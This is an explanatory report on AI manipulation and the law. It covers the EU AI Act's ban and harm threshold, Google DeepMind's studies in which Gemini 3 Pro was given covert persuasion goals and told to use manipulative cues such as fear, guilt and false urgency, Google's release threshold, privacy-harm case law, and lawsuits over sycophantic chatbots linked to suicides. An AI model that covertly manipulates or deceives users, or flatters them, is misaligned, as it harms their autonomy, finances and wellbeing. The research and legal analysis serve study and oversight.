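The European Commission says in its guidelines that regulators should interpret all the prohibitions in Article 5 narrowly, because violations of them interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines in the Act. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined €140 million. Jarovsky explains that the maximum for small companies is the lower of the two amounts.

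A high fine is a reason for caution, but it does not by itself explain why the ban on manipulation requires a further harm. The nudification ban carries the same maximum fine and requires no proof of harm.

A better argument for the threshold is that manipulation is much harder to identify. An inspector can look at a picture and ask whether the person in it consented. With persuasion, there is nothing so definite to examine, and people do not usually ask permission before trying to change someone's mind. *Recital 29*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, says that common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Without a threshold, a regulator would have to decide whether every emotional advertisement went too far. In politics, officials would have to judge which arguments had misled voters, and a government could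 abuse that power.

Critics doubt that the threshold makes the law clearer. Before the Act was final, Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann argued that Article 5 used ambiguous terms and did not specify which manipulation techniques it covered. The Commission has since partly answered this objection by giving many examples of techniques, but it has done less to clarify how much harm is needed for the ban to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the threshold is high and contains "some highly subjective elements", and it expects the ban to be difficult to apply to influence on people's values and opinions.

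The threshold also produces odd results. Two companies could use the same lie on the same kind of person, and only the one whose victim had savings to lose would break the law. Defenders can answer that consumer law, data protection law and the rules on labelling AI cover many of the smaller cases. That works for the coat and probably for the million people who lost €2 each, but not for someone whom a labelled chatbot has deceived about politics. A narrower ban without a harm condition could cover that case, such as a ban on AI systems that present invented eyewitness testimony as real. An inspector could check whether the witness exists, much as she can check whether the person in a picture gave consent.

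### Who enforces the ban

National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may file. If a case crosses borders, the authority must inform the Commission and the authorities in other countries, and the Commission can decide whether the system is prohibited. The Future of Privacy Forum, in another post in its series on the bans, describes the arrangement as highly fragmented and decentralised.

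Complaints will work better for bans on harms that victims can notice. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself knows she has been harmed. On the day the ban on apps that make such pictures began, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the apps reach people through their platforms. Hannah would also notice that her €40,000 was gone. In the second version, she would have a new opinion about a tax and would probably think she had reached it by herself.

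## Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

People manipulated by a chatbot may never find out, but experimenters can ask for their opinions before and after the conversation. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did this in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's Gemini 3 Pro model changed more minds than written arguments did in finance and public policy, but mostly not in health. When the model discussed public policy, instructions to manipulate more than tripled the number of replies containing manipulative tactics. The instructions did not make the model detectably more persuasive.

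### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives a person facts and reasons, and succeeds only if those hold up to her scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses her reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They class deception as manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief, so their definition requires intent.

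The researchers then distinguish two ways manipulation harms people, following a 2024 paper that two of them co-wrote. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it fails to respect a person's freedom to think a decision through. It causes outcome harm only if it changes what she believes or does in a way that goes against her interests.

Suppose a chatbot exaggerates the risk of burglary to sell a man an alarm. If he refuses, he suffers only process harm, but if he buys an alarm he does not need, he also suffers outcome harm. On this account, the Zurich researchers' invented life stories harmed even the Reddit members who were not persuaded.

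Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm as the share of the model's replies that contain a manipulative tactic, which they call a cue. They measure outcome harm as the change in people's beliefs and behaviour, compared with a group that never talked to the AI.

### Three conditions and three tasks

Each participant first marked a view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions:

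- **Cards:** The participant read cards with written arguments that favoured one side.
- **Covert goal:** The participant exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. The instructions also told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- **Told to manipulate:** The model had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.

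Participants then marked their view again and made two decisions about whether to act on it. One was a commitment in principle, and the other involved their bonus for taking part.

| Domain | View on the scale | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | Support for a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Sign a petition | Donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group |
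| Finance | How to split an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one | Discuss the strategy with a financial adviser | Invest an extra $1 bonus in the strategy |
| Health | Which of two supplements to prefer | Consult a health adviser | Give up some of the bonus for a trial supply |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious. A review board at Google DeepMind, chaired by outside academics, supervised the studies, and participants had to pass a quiz on the debriefing at the end.

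The researchers counted belief change in two ways. A participant who started neutral or on the favoured side had a "strengthened" belief if she moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. A participant who started on the other side had a "flipped" belief if she crossed the midpoint. These cut-offs are crude, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 10 to 49 does not.

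### Results in finance, policy and health

The percentages below come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues publish. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Policy: petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
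| Policy: donation | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Finance: adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: investment | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

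The model had its largest effects in finance. Akbulut and colleagues report them as odds ratios, which can make effects sound bigger than they are. The odds of strengthened beliefs in finance rose from about one in five with the cards to about even in the "told to manipulate" condition, a ratio of 4.76. The share of people affected roughly tripled.

One possible explanation they offer is that a conversation helped participants engage with the technical details better than cards did. If so, part of the effect came from participants understanding the investment better, which is not a harm.

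In health, the model with only a covert goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Participants found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards on medical topics made it stick closely to the information it had been given. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' opinions.

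King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the research, says that the AI was least effective on health, which is true only in comparison with the cards. When told to manipulate, the model flipped a larger share of eligible participants in health (55%) than in public policy (49%). Neither comparison shows which subject is safer, because people probably give up a preference between two unfamiliar supplements more easily than a political opinion.

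### Differences between countries

Results differed between at least two of the countries on all 12 combinations of domain and outcome. The Indian sample differed from the British or American sample in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American samples differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves or their money in policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A change on the belief scale therefore does not reliably predict what people will do.

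Akbulut and colleagues conclude that companies should test for manipulation in the countries where they offer their models. The advice is sensible, but these comparisons do not show that AI manipulates people more easily in one country than in another. The comparisons pool all three conditions, including the cards, and the policies, funds and bonuses also varied by country. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign petitions, regardless of what persuaded them.

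### Counting manipulative cues

The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- attacks on an out-group ("othering and maligning")
- doubt about the people and institutions around the user
- doubt about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity.

A language model labelled every reply in the public policy studies. It found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the tested model had only a covert goal, without being told to manipulate.

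The goal of persuading someone probably accounts for most of that 8.8%. In conversations with simulated users, the judge found cues in 22.3% of replies from a model with a covert goal, but in only 1.9% of replies from a model that was simply helping the user decide. Cues were more than twice as common with simulated users as with real people under the same kind of instructions, so simulations are a poor way to estimate how often people will encounter manipulation.

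The judge agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with ordinary human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. Experts who reviewed a few of the difficult cases agreed with those raters no more often than chance, and with the judge only slightly more often. Even people who had read the same definitions could not agree on what to count as manipulation, whereas two inspectors measuring a machine's stopping distance can get the same result.

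Some of the disagreement is about facts. A warning that facial recognition will lead to the arrest of innocent people is a manipulative appeal to fear only if it exaggerates the danger. To label it correctly, the judge has to know how great the danger is.

### More cues without more success

Akbulut and colleagues hoped that cues might predict outcomes, so that a company could estimate how much a model would influence people by examining its replies before release. The public policy results do not support this. The model told to manipulate used cues in more than three times as many replies as the model with only a covert goal, but the two conditions differed by less than four percentage points on every outcome, and none of those differences was statistically significant.

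Results for individual cues were also mixed. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of cues they tested. The model may, for example, have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting.

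In the other two domains, finance and health, manipulation instructions strengthened more beliefs than a covert goal alone, and in health they also flipped more. But the researchers did not count cues in these domains, because they had validated the judge only for public policy. Cues might predict success in one subject and not in another, so a company would have to test each subject separately with real people.

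Other attempts to measure harm through a chatbot's behaviour have the same problem. Microsoft's detector flags replies that could plausibly lead to psychological harm, but someone still has to find out which of those behaviours cause it. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, measures how often models attempt persuasion. In August 2025, four leading models tried to persuade nearly every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories. A count of attempts is useful for comparing models, but it is weak evidence of how many people would change their minds.

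The missing correlation matters much less, however, to anyone who thinks manipulation is harmful in itself. On that view, the cue count measures process harm directly, even if it predicts the outcome badly. Counting cues still requires a judge that can recognize difficult cases.

### What a change of mind leaves open

Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it cannot separate manipulation from good argument. Suppose a participant moves money out of the risky fund because the chatbot points out that the fund could lose 25% in a bad year, compared with 2% for the steady fund. She has understood a real difference, but she counts the same as someone the chatbot frightened into moving money. The studies had no condition in which an AI argued openly for one side using only accurate evidence, which could have shown how much manipulation added.

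The researchers' definition of an outcome harm also requires the outcome to be against the person's interests. The finance task does not show which split between the funds was better for a particular participant, and the researchers had the model argue for the steady fund in some conversations and the risky one in others. Applying the formula for expected harm to these results would require a value for each choice. The advice measure is even harder to interpret as harm, because it counts agreeing to see a financial adviser as a success for the chatbot, although the adviser might well talk the participant out of the plan.

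These gaps exist mainly because it would be unethical for researchers to cause real harm to find out whether a chatbot can. Akbulut and colleagues also wanted to detect effects below the "significant harm" that the EU's ban requires, because small effects on individuals could add up across a society. Both reasons are good, but a willingness to risk a $1 bonus is weak evidence about what someone would do with her savings. King describes the method as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but also cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

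Because Gemini 3 Pro was instructed to persuade, the studies show what it could do for somebody who wanted to influence people, but not how often it manipulates users who ask an ordinary question. They also exclude companionship and romance, where a chatbot would have months to gain someone's trust.

A survey at the end of the studies came closer to measuring deception directly, by asking participants how far they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. In finance, the average answer was 3.8 out of 5 in both AI conditions, although the chatbot was instructed to promote one of the funds. Many participants therefore seem to have had a false belief about whose interests it was serving. Akbulut and colleagues treat the answers only as impressions of the model, but researchers could use a question like this to detect deception without anyone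 having to lose money.

### The number and accuracy of claims

Research on political persuasion suggests why emotional tactics may have added so little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference.

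To test this, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned instructions to the models. For each instruction, they compared the average number of factual claims in a conversation with participants' attitudes afterwards. This is better evidence than the correlations for individual cues in the DeepMind studies, because a participant's resistance could not affect which instructions the model received. An instruction might still make a model more persuasive in ways other than increasing the number of claims.

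*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports the explanation. When the researchers limited how much the AI could write, it became about as persuasive as a human. The number of checkable claims also helped predict which human persuaders did well.

A chatbot can seem to persuade rationally by supplying many facts, even if some are wrong. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked the models' claims and found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. DeepMind's cue count can miss such inaccuracy. Akbulut and colleagues include misrepresentation in their definition of manipulation, but an invented statistic counts as one of the eight cues only if it also does something else, such as stir up fear. A model could therefore persuade people with many calm, partly false claims and still score low on process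 harm.

Counting false claims would fill part of this gap, and it is easier to check a claim against the evidence than to judge whether a fear is excessive.

### Google's manipulation threshold

Google uses studies like these to help decide whether to release a model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the first such level for manipulation in September 2025. The current wording is in version 3.1, from April 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that this was still the newest version in September 2026.

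A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" through its interactions with people in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified, and if this would reasonably result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Additional harm means harm beyond what would happen without generative AI, much as the experiments compare the model with cards. The definition gives no figures for "substantially" or "severe", and Google describes the level as exploratory.

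Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model manipulated people more effectively than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models did. The model did not reach even the alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below the critical level. Akbulut and colleagues' paper expands on the experiments behind this result. A model can evidently change many people's choices in an experiment and still be acceptable for release. Independent testers have since tested a newer model for manipulation, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

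According to Google's 2025 report, the framework "focuses on outcome harms", which include economic, physical and psychological harm and damage to democracy. It therefore covers far more than the engineering definition, but it leaves out process harm, which Google's researchers consider a harm in itself. A model could use manipulative cues in every reply without reaching the threshold, as long as no one could reasonably expect severe harm.

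The 2026 framework also has a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and models that might undermine human control, but not manipulation. A model that could manipulate a few people into giving up their savings would therefore not reach any of the framework's levels.

If a model did reach the manipulation threshold, Google recommends protecting it from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It does not recommend the strictest security, because it expects the harm to develop slowly and thinks society could defend itself. Before releasing the model to the public, Google would add safeguards and prepare a safety case.

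Google may also take into account what other companies' models can do. It reasons that its own model would probably add little risk if a rival has already released an equally manipulative model with few safeguards. By this reasoning, a chatbot's lie also looks harmless if a salesman would have told the same lie anyway.

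## Privacy claims and the proof of harm without injury

An experiment can show that a chatbot changed more minds in one group than in another, but a court usually wants to know what happened to the person suing. Judges have argued about how to prove nonphysical harm for longest in privacy law, because people whose data is misused often don't lose money or become ill. In the United States, thousands of people whom a credit agency had wrongly flagged as possible terrorists could not sue for damages, because they could not prove that the agency had told anyone else. In the EU, claimants can win damages for even slight upset, but they have to prove that they suffered it.

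### The terrorist alert

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California to buy a car. After he and his wife agreed on a price, the dealer ran a credit check. A salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name, and Ramirez later cancelled a trip to Mexico.

The credit report came from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies. For businesses that requested it, TransUnion used software to compare their customers' names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. TransUnion had already lost a similar case, after matching a woman born in 1944 with one born in 1971. It then began to require that names match exactly and to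 write "potential match" instead of "match", but it still did not compare birth dates.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. If an agency willfully breaks the rules, a consumer can claim statutory damages of between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, as well as punitive damages. The jury awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

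In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of the class could not sue. Both sides had agreed that TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 class members to potential creditors during the seven months in question, and those people could claim damages for the alerts. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files but had not shown that TransUnion sent it to any business.

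### A harm with a historical analogue

Anyone who sues in an American federal court needs "standing", or a personal stake in the case. She must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and that the court can remedy. Bodily injury and financial loss count as concrete. An intangible harm counts if it has a "close relationship" to a harm that American courts have traditionally let people sue over, such as damage to a reputation or the disclosure of private information, even if the two don't match exactly.

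Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the majority opinion, likened the harm suffered by the 1,853 people to defamation. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was literally true, but he considered being labelled a potential terrorist close enough to being labelled a terrorist. But nobody can sue for defamation unless the statement reached a third party. Kavanaugh compared the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer, and wrote that such a letter "does not harm anyone".

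Those 6,332 people also argued that TransUnion might have sent out their reports at any moment. Kavanaugh answered that a court can order a defendant to stop if a risk is imminent and substantial, but the risk alone does not entitle anyone to damages. He gave the example of a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, with nothing to claim damages for. He also remarked that many of the plaintiffs would first learn of their "injury" when they received a check for it. They had no evidence that most of them knew about the alerts, or that the risk had distressed them.

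That remark is a problem for anyone who wants courts to deal with deception. The people in the TransUnion case happened not to know about the alerts, but a person who has been successfully deceived never knows. In a class action, someone who has discovered the deception sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, including people who haven't discovered it. Since the ruling, each class member must have suffered a concrete harm to receive damages in federal court.

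### The dissents

In a dissent that three other justices joined, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the majority had the history wrong. When the United States was founded, a landowner could sue a trespasser without showing any damage, because the trespasser had violated the landowner's own right. A plaintiff had to show damage only if the defendant had broken a duty to the whole community, for example by letting too many animals graze on public land. TransUnion owed its duty of accuracy to each consumer, so Thomas thought each of them could sue. Ripstein makes much the same argument about the stranger who naps in someone else's bed.

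Thomas also thought the risk was real enough. TransUnion had sent alerts about nearly a quarter of the class in only seven months, and he asked what percentage would satisfy the majority if that did not.

In a separate dissent, Justice Elena Kagan accused the majority of turning standing into "a tool of judicial aggrandizement" (quoted in *SCOTUS Opinion*, a summary by the law firm Jackson & Campbell). Howe (2021), in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*, explains that Kagan accepted the need for a concrete injury but expected to reach the same result as Thomas in nearly every case.

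The ruling binds only federal courts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) points out that state courts may still hear such cases, and that Thomas thought the decision might prove a "pyrrhic victory" for companies.

### Slight but proven damage in Europe

An Austrian case resembled that of the 6,332, except that the claimant knew what the company had done. From 2017, the postal company Österreichische Post used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic data, and sold the results for targeted advertising. The algorithm inferred that one man had a strong affinity for a particular party. The company did not pass this inference on to anyone, but he was offended and felt exposed, and he asked for €1,000 in compensation.

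The Austrian courts ordered the company to stop processing his data. The lower courts refused him compensation because Austrian law required his bad feelings to reach a threshold of seriousness. Austria's supreme court then asked the EU's highest court whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, allowed such a threshold. Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for "material or non-material damage".

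In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a claimant must prove that the company broke the GDPR, that he suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage. A breach alone is not enough, since the mention of damage in Article 82 would then be unnecessary. But the damage does not have to be serious. The judges reasoned that the GDPR contains no threshold of seriousness and calls for a broad interpretation of damage, and that national courts would set different thresholds.

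This threshold is much lower than the "significant harm" required by the EU's ban on manipulative AI. Temporary discomfort does not normally count as significant harm. One reason for the difference may be that breaching the ban can cost a company millions of euros in fines, whereas compensation under Article 82 only covers the damage a person suffered. The Court of Justice held that punitive damages are not required and left it to national law to decide how to calculate compensation.

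The judgment does not explain how to tell non-material damage from ordinary annoyance. A commentary in EU Law Live agrees with critics that the judges could have been much clearer about this, although it defends the ruling in other respects.

### Fear, loss of control and the sums awarded

The Court of Justice has since ruled on several less tangible kinds of damage. In December 2023, in a claim against Bulgaria's tax agency after hackers had published data on millions of people, it held that a well-founded fear that someone will misuse the data can itself be damage. A month later it considered a claim against a German electronics shop that had handed one customer's paperwork to another. The shop got the papers back within about half an hour, and nobody had read them. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not justify compensation.

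In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held in a Bulgarian case that even a temporary loss of control over personal data can be damage, without any further consequences. The claimant still has to show that she suffered such damage. The following month, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this reasoning to people whose data strangers had collected in bulk from Facebook. It accepted loss of control as damage in itself and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation.

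Sums of this size are typical when the claimant suffered no further consequences. In January 2025 the EU's General Court, applying a parallel law for EU institutions, ordered the European Commission to pay a man €400 because a Commission website had sent his IP address to Meta in the United States. One person has little reason to go to court for €100, but a company that had to pay it to a million people would owe €100 million.

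### Six harms to autonomy

Citron and Solove (2022) argue in *Privacy Harms* that American courts have no coherent concept of harm in privacy cases. They sort privacy harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Autonomy harms, which they divide into six kinds, restrict or unduly influence people's choices.

| Kind of autonomy harm | Example | Response of American courts |
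| --- | --- | --- |
| Coercion: undue pressure on a choice | A clinic refuses to treat a patient unless she lets it use her data for marketing | Few cases, but Citron and Solove expect courts to recognize it |
| Manipulation: undue influence on a decision | A political consultancy uses personal data to sway voters | Few private lawsuits |
| Failure to inform: withholding information that people need to make a decision | An employer does not show a job applicant her background check | One appeals court found harm, because she could have responded to it |
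| Thwarted expectations: breaking promises about data | A bank sells customers' data against its own privacy policy | A court found no harm, because customers could decline the offers they received |
| Lack of control: being unable to limit how others use one's data | A cable company keeps a subscriber's data when it should delete them | Two appeals courts found no concrete harm, while some other courts have accepted loss of control |
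| Chilling effects: discouraging people from lawful activities | Users of a dating app stop sharing their HIV status after learning that the app passed it on | Courts are inconsistent |

This list comes closer to treating loss of autonomy as a harm in itself than any legal definition discussed so far. It also covers more than a lasting loss of the ability to make decisions, since manipulation can affect a single decision. Deception can fall under manipulation, failure to inform or thwarted expectations, though it is not a separate item.

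Some dispute that a thwarted expectation is a harm. Citron and Solove discuss an objection by James Cooper and Joshua Wright, who imagine an app that shares data about how often someone uses her oven. Cooper and Wright argue that the user may be surprised without being harmed, so a rule based on expectations would cover too much. Citron and Solove reply that a market cannot work fairly if people are wrong about what they are getting. Their reply explains why a regulator should care about the app, but it is less clear that each surprised user is worse off.

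Citron and Solove's typology of privacy harms draws heavily on what courts have said. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) argues that people experience privacy harms very differently from how legal frameworks such as this one describe them.

American lawyers already work around the courts' narrow view of harm. People who sued Apple for letting apps collect their data persuaded a judge that they had suffered harm because sending the data drained their phones' batteries. Citron and Solove call such arguments a legal fiction, because people don't bring these suits to recover the cost of electricity.

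### What the lawsuit is for

Citron and Solove's main proposal is that the need to prove harm should depend on the purpose of the lawsuit. They distinguish three purposes:

- **Compensation:** The court makes up for a person's loss, so she has to prove that she suffered one.
- **Deterrence:** The court makes breaking the law expensive enough to discourage it, so what matters is the size of the penalty.
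- **Equity:** The court puts things right by other means, such as ordering a company to delete data, so it only needs to find a problem that it can fix.

Melody Stoops bought 35 mobile phones to catch telemarketers who called them illegally. The law on such calls lets people claim $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if it was deliberate. A judge dismissed her case because she had wanted the calls and they had not invaded her privacy. Citron and Solove think her motive should not have mattered, because Congress had offered the money to encourage people to enforce the law, as she was doing.

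Regulators cannot easily take over this work. In one year, Americans made 47,704 complaints under the same law, and the federal agency responsible issued 23 citations.

The proposal answers Kavanaugh's point about the surprise check. If the aim is to deter TransUnion from careless matching, it does not matter whether the people who receive the money knew about the alerts. But the proposal does not answer his constitutional objection, because he thought federal courts have no power to hear a damages claim from someone who was not harmed, whatever its purpose.

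### Hannah in three legal systems

A chatbot posing as Karl, a retired bank clerk, turned Hannah against a wealth tax with a story about neighbours who did not exist. She lost no money. Suppose the company used data about her political views without her consent to choose the story. For the American version, suppose also that Congress has passed a law that lets anyone deceived by an AI system claim $500.

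| Rule | Hannah never finds out | Hannah finds out and is upset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *TransUnion* | No damages, even if someone else brings a class action | Doubtful |
| Article 82 of the GDPR | None in practice, because she does not know to claim | A small sum, if she proves that the misuse of her data upset her |
| Citron and Solove, compensation | Manipulation counts as a harm, though its value is hard to set | The same, plus compensation for distress |
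| Citron and Solove, deterrence | The company pays without proof of harm to her | The same |

In the American case, Hannah would need a historical analogue. Defamation does not fit, because Karl said nothing false about her. Fraud is closer, but it traditionally requires a financial loss. Intrusion on her privacy does not fit well either, since she enjoyed Karl's messages. One federal appeals court has held that the buzz of a single unwelcome advertising text is a concrete harm. Hannah could therefore have a better claim against a company that sent her one unwelcome text than against a company that deceived her for weeks.

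In the EU, she would struggle to prove causation. Article 82 of the GDPR covers damage from unlawful use of personal data, so she would have to show that the company's use of her political views upset her, not only Karl's lies. If Karl had told everyone the same story without using any personal data, she would have no claim under the GDPR. She would need a law against deception, and the AI Act's ban probably does not cover her either.

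Citron and Solove's approach is the most favorable to her, but someone would still have to decide that Karl's story was manipulation. Citron and Solove concede that the line between persuasion and manipulation is contestable. They also cite the legal scholar Shaun Spencer, who doubts that plaintiffs could prove that a manipulative message caused their decision.

### Reasons for and against strict proof

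The practical argument for requiring strict proof of harm is that small claims add up. If a chatbot with ten million users misled each user once, a minimum award of $100 per person would cost its developer $1 billion, even if most of the errors were trivial. Citron and Solove accept that such sums can bankrupt companies and discourage useful products, and that many class actions mainly enrich lawyers.

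Kavanaugh bases his constitutional argument on the separation of powers, using the example of a woman in Hawaii who sues a factory for polluting land in Maine. He argues that if Congress could allow such suits, private lawyers would decide which laws to enforce and how aggressively, instead of the elected government. This is a good reason to turn away the woman in Hawaii, who has no connection to the land, but a weaker reason to turn away the 6,332 class members, because the alerts were about them and were in their own files. As Thomas objected, his argument also lets judges overrule an elected legislature about which rights deserve protection.

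Requiring strict proof of harm also lets a company do a little harm to a great many people without paying damages, because no single person has lost enough to sue. In the Fair Credit Reporting Act, Congress restricted people's right to sue under state law for defamation and invasion of privacy, and gave them the right to sue under the Act in return. Citron and Solove point out that people without a concrete harm may now have neither right.

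The EU can be stricter about private claims because they are not its main way of enforcing the GDPR. The Court of Justice of the European Union notes that authorities can fine a company without showing that it damaged anyone. American regulators have some of this freedom. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can act against a misleading business practice without identifying a victim. When it has to show substantial injury, it can count a small harm to many people. A political lie like Karl's would probably fall outside its powers unless he was also selling something.

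### Fixed damages as a compromise

Statutory damages are a compromise. The legislature sets the amount in advance, so courts don't have to value the harm, including distress, that a false alert or an unwanted call caused a particular person. The range for credit reports, $100 to $1,000, is high enough to make a class action worthwhile.

American courts have weakened fixed damages as a remedy for privacy violations. Under the Privacy Act, which covers federal agencies, the Supreme Court has allowed the minimum award only to people who prove actual damage, and it does not count distress as actual damage. In 2016 it held that people suing in federal court over a violation of a statute must still show concrete harm, and in the TransUnion case it applied this requirement to every class member seeking damages. Fixed damages still work in some state courts. The Illinois Supreme Court, for example,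 has held that people can sue a company for mishandling their fingerprints or other biometric data without showing actual injury.

Total damages could still ruin a company, but a legislature could reduce that risk by capping what a company has to pay for any one breach. Citron and Solove suggest letting courts dismiss a case if a regulator has already done enough to deter the company.

A fixed payment also requires a breach that a court can recognize. A court can easily establish whether an agency sent someone her credit file, but it is much harder to establish whether a chatbot manipulated her, as the disagreements among Google DeepMind's raters showed. A law that set a fixed payment for AI deception would therefore work best if it named specific acts, such as a chatbot claiming to be human. The company's records would show whether Karl had told Hannah that he was a retired bank clerk, and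 Hannah would not have to prove what the lie had done to her.

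## Lawsuits over chatbots and psychological injury

The best-known American lawsuits over chatbots rest mainly on older rules about wrongful death, negligence, defective products and misleading advertising. These rules differ in the harm a plaintiff must prove. The parents of a boy who died can bring claims that a woman who recovered from a delusion cannot, and a state can sue over a false promise of safety without proving that the promise injured any particular person.

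Most of the plaintiffs' claims about the chatbots remain unproven. The first prominent case settled before trial. In the largest group of cases, which concern OpenAI's ChatGPT, the two sides were still arguing in December 2026 over whether the chatbot is a product.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to it within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family, quit a basketball team and felt he had fallen in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after his last exchange with the character.

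Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's language model and rehired the founders. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims, and that the app was a service rather than a product.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether it would support a claim, so the ruling did not establish what the app did to Sewell. Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. Speech has to express something, and she thought the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model do.

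The case settled in January 2026, before any court had tested the evidence. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman had warned that early wins like the ruling that let this case proceed might give plaintiffs false hope, though he also thought such lawsuits might destroy the AI industry.

### The private suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits followed on 6 November, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and "dangerously sycophantic" (too ready to flatter and agree with users). Five of these first eight cases involve a death, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

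In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues in these cases that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from product liability law. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a separate suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, in which the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

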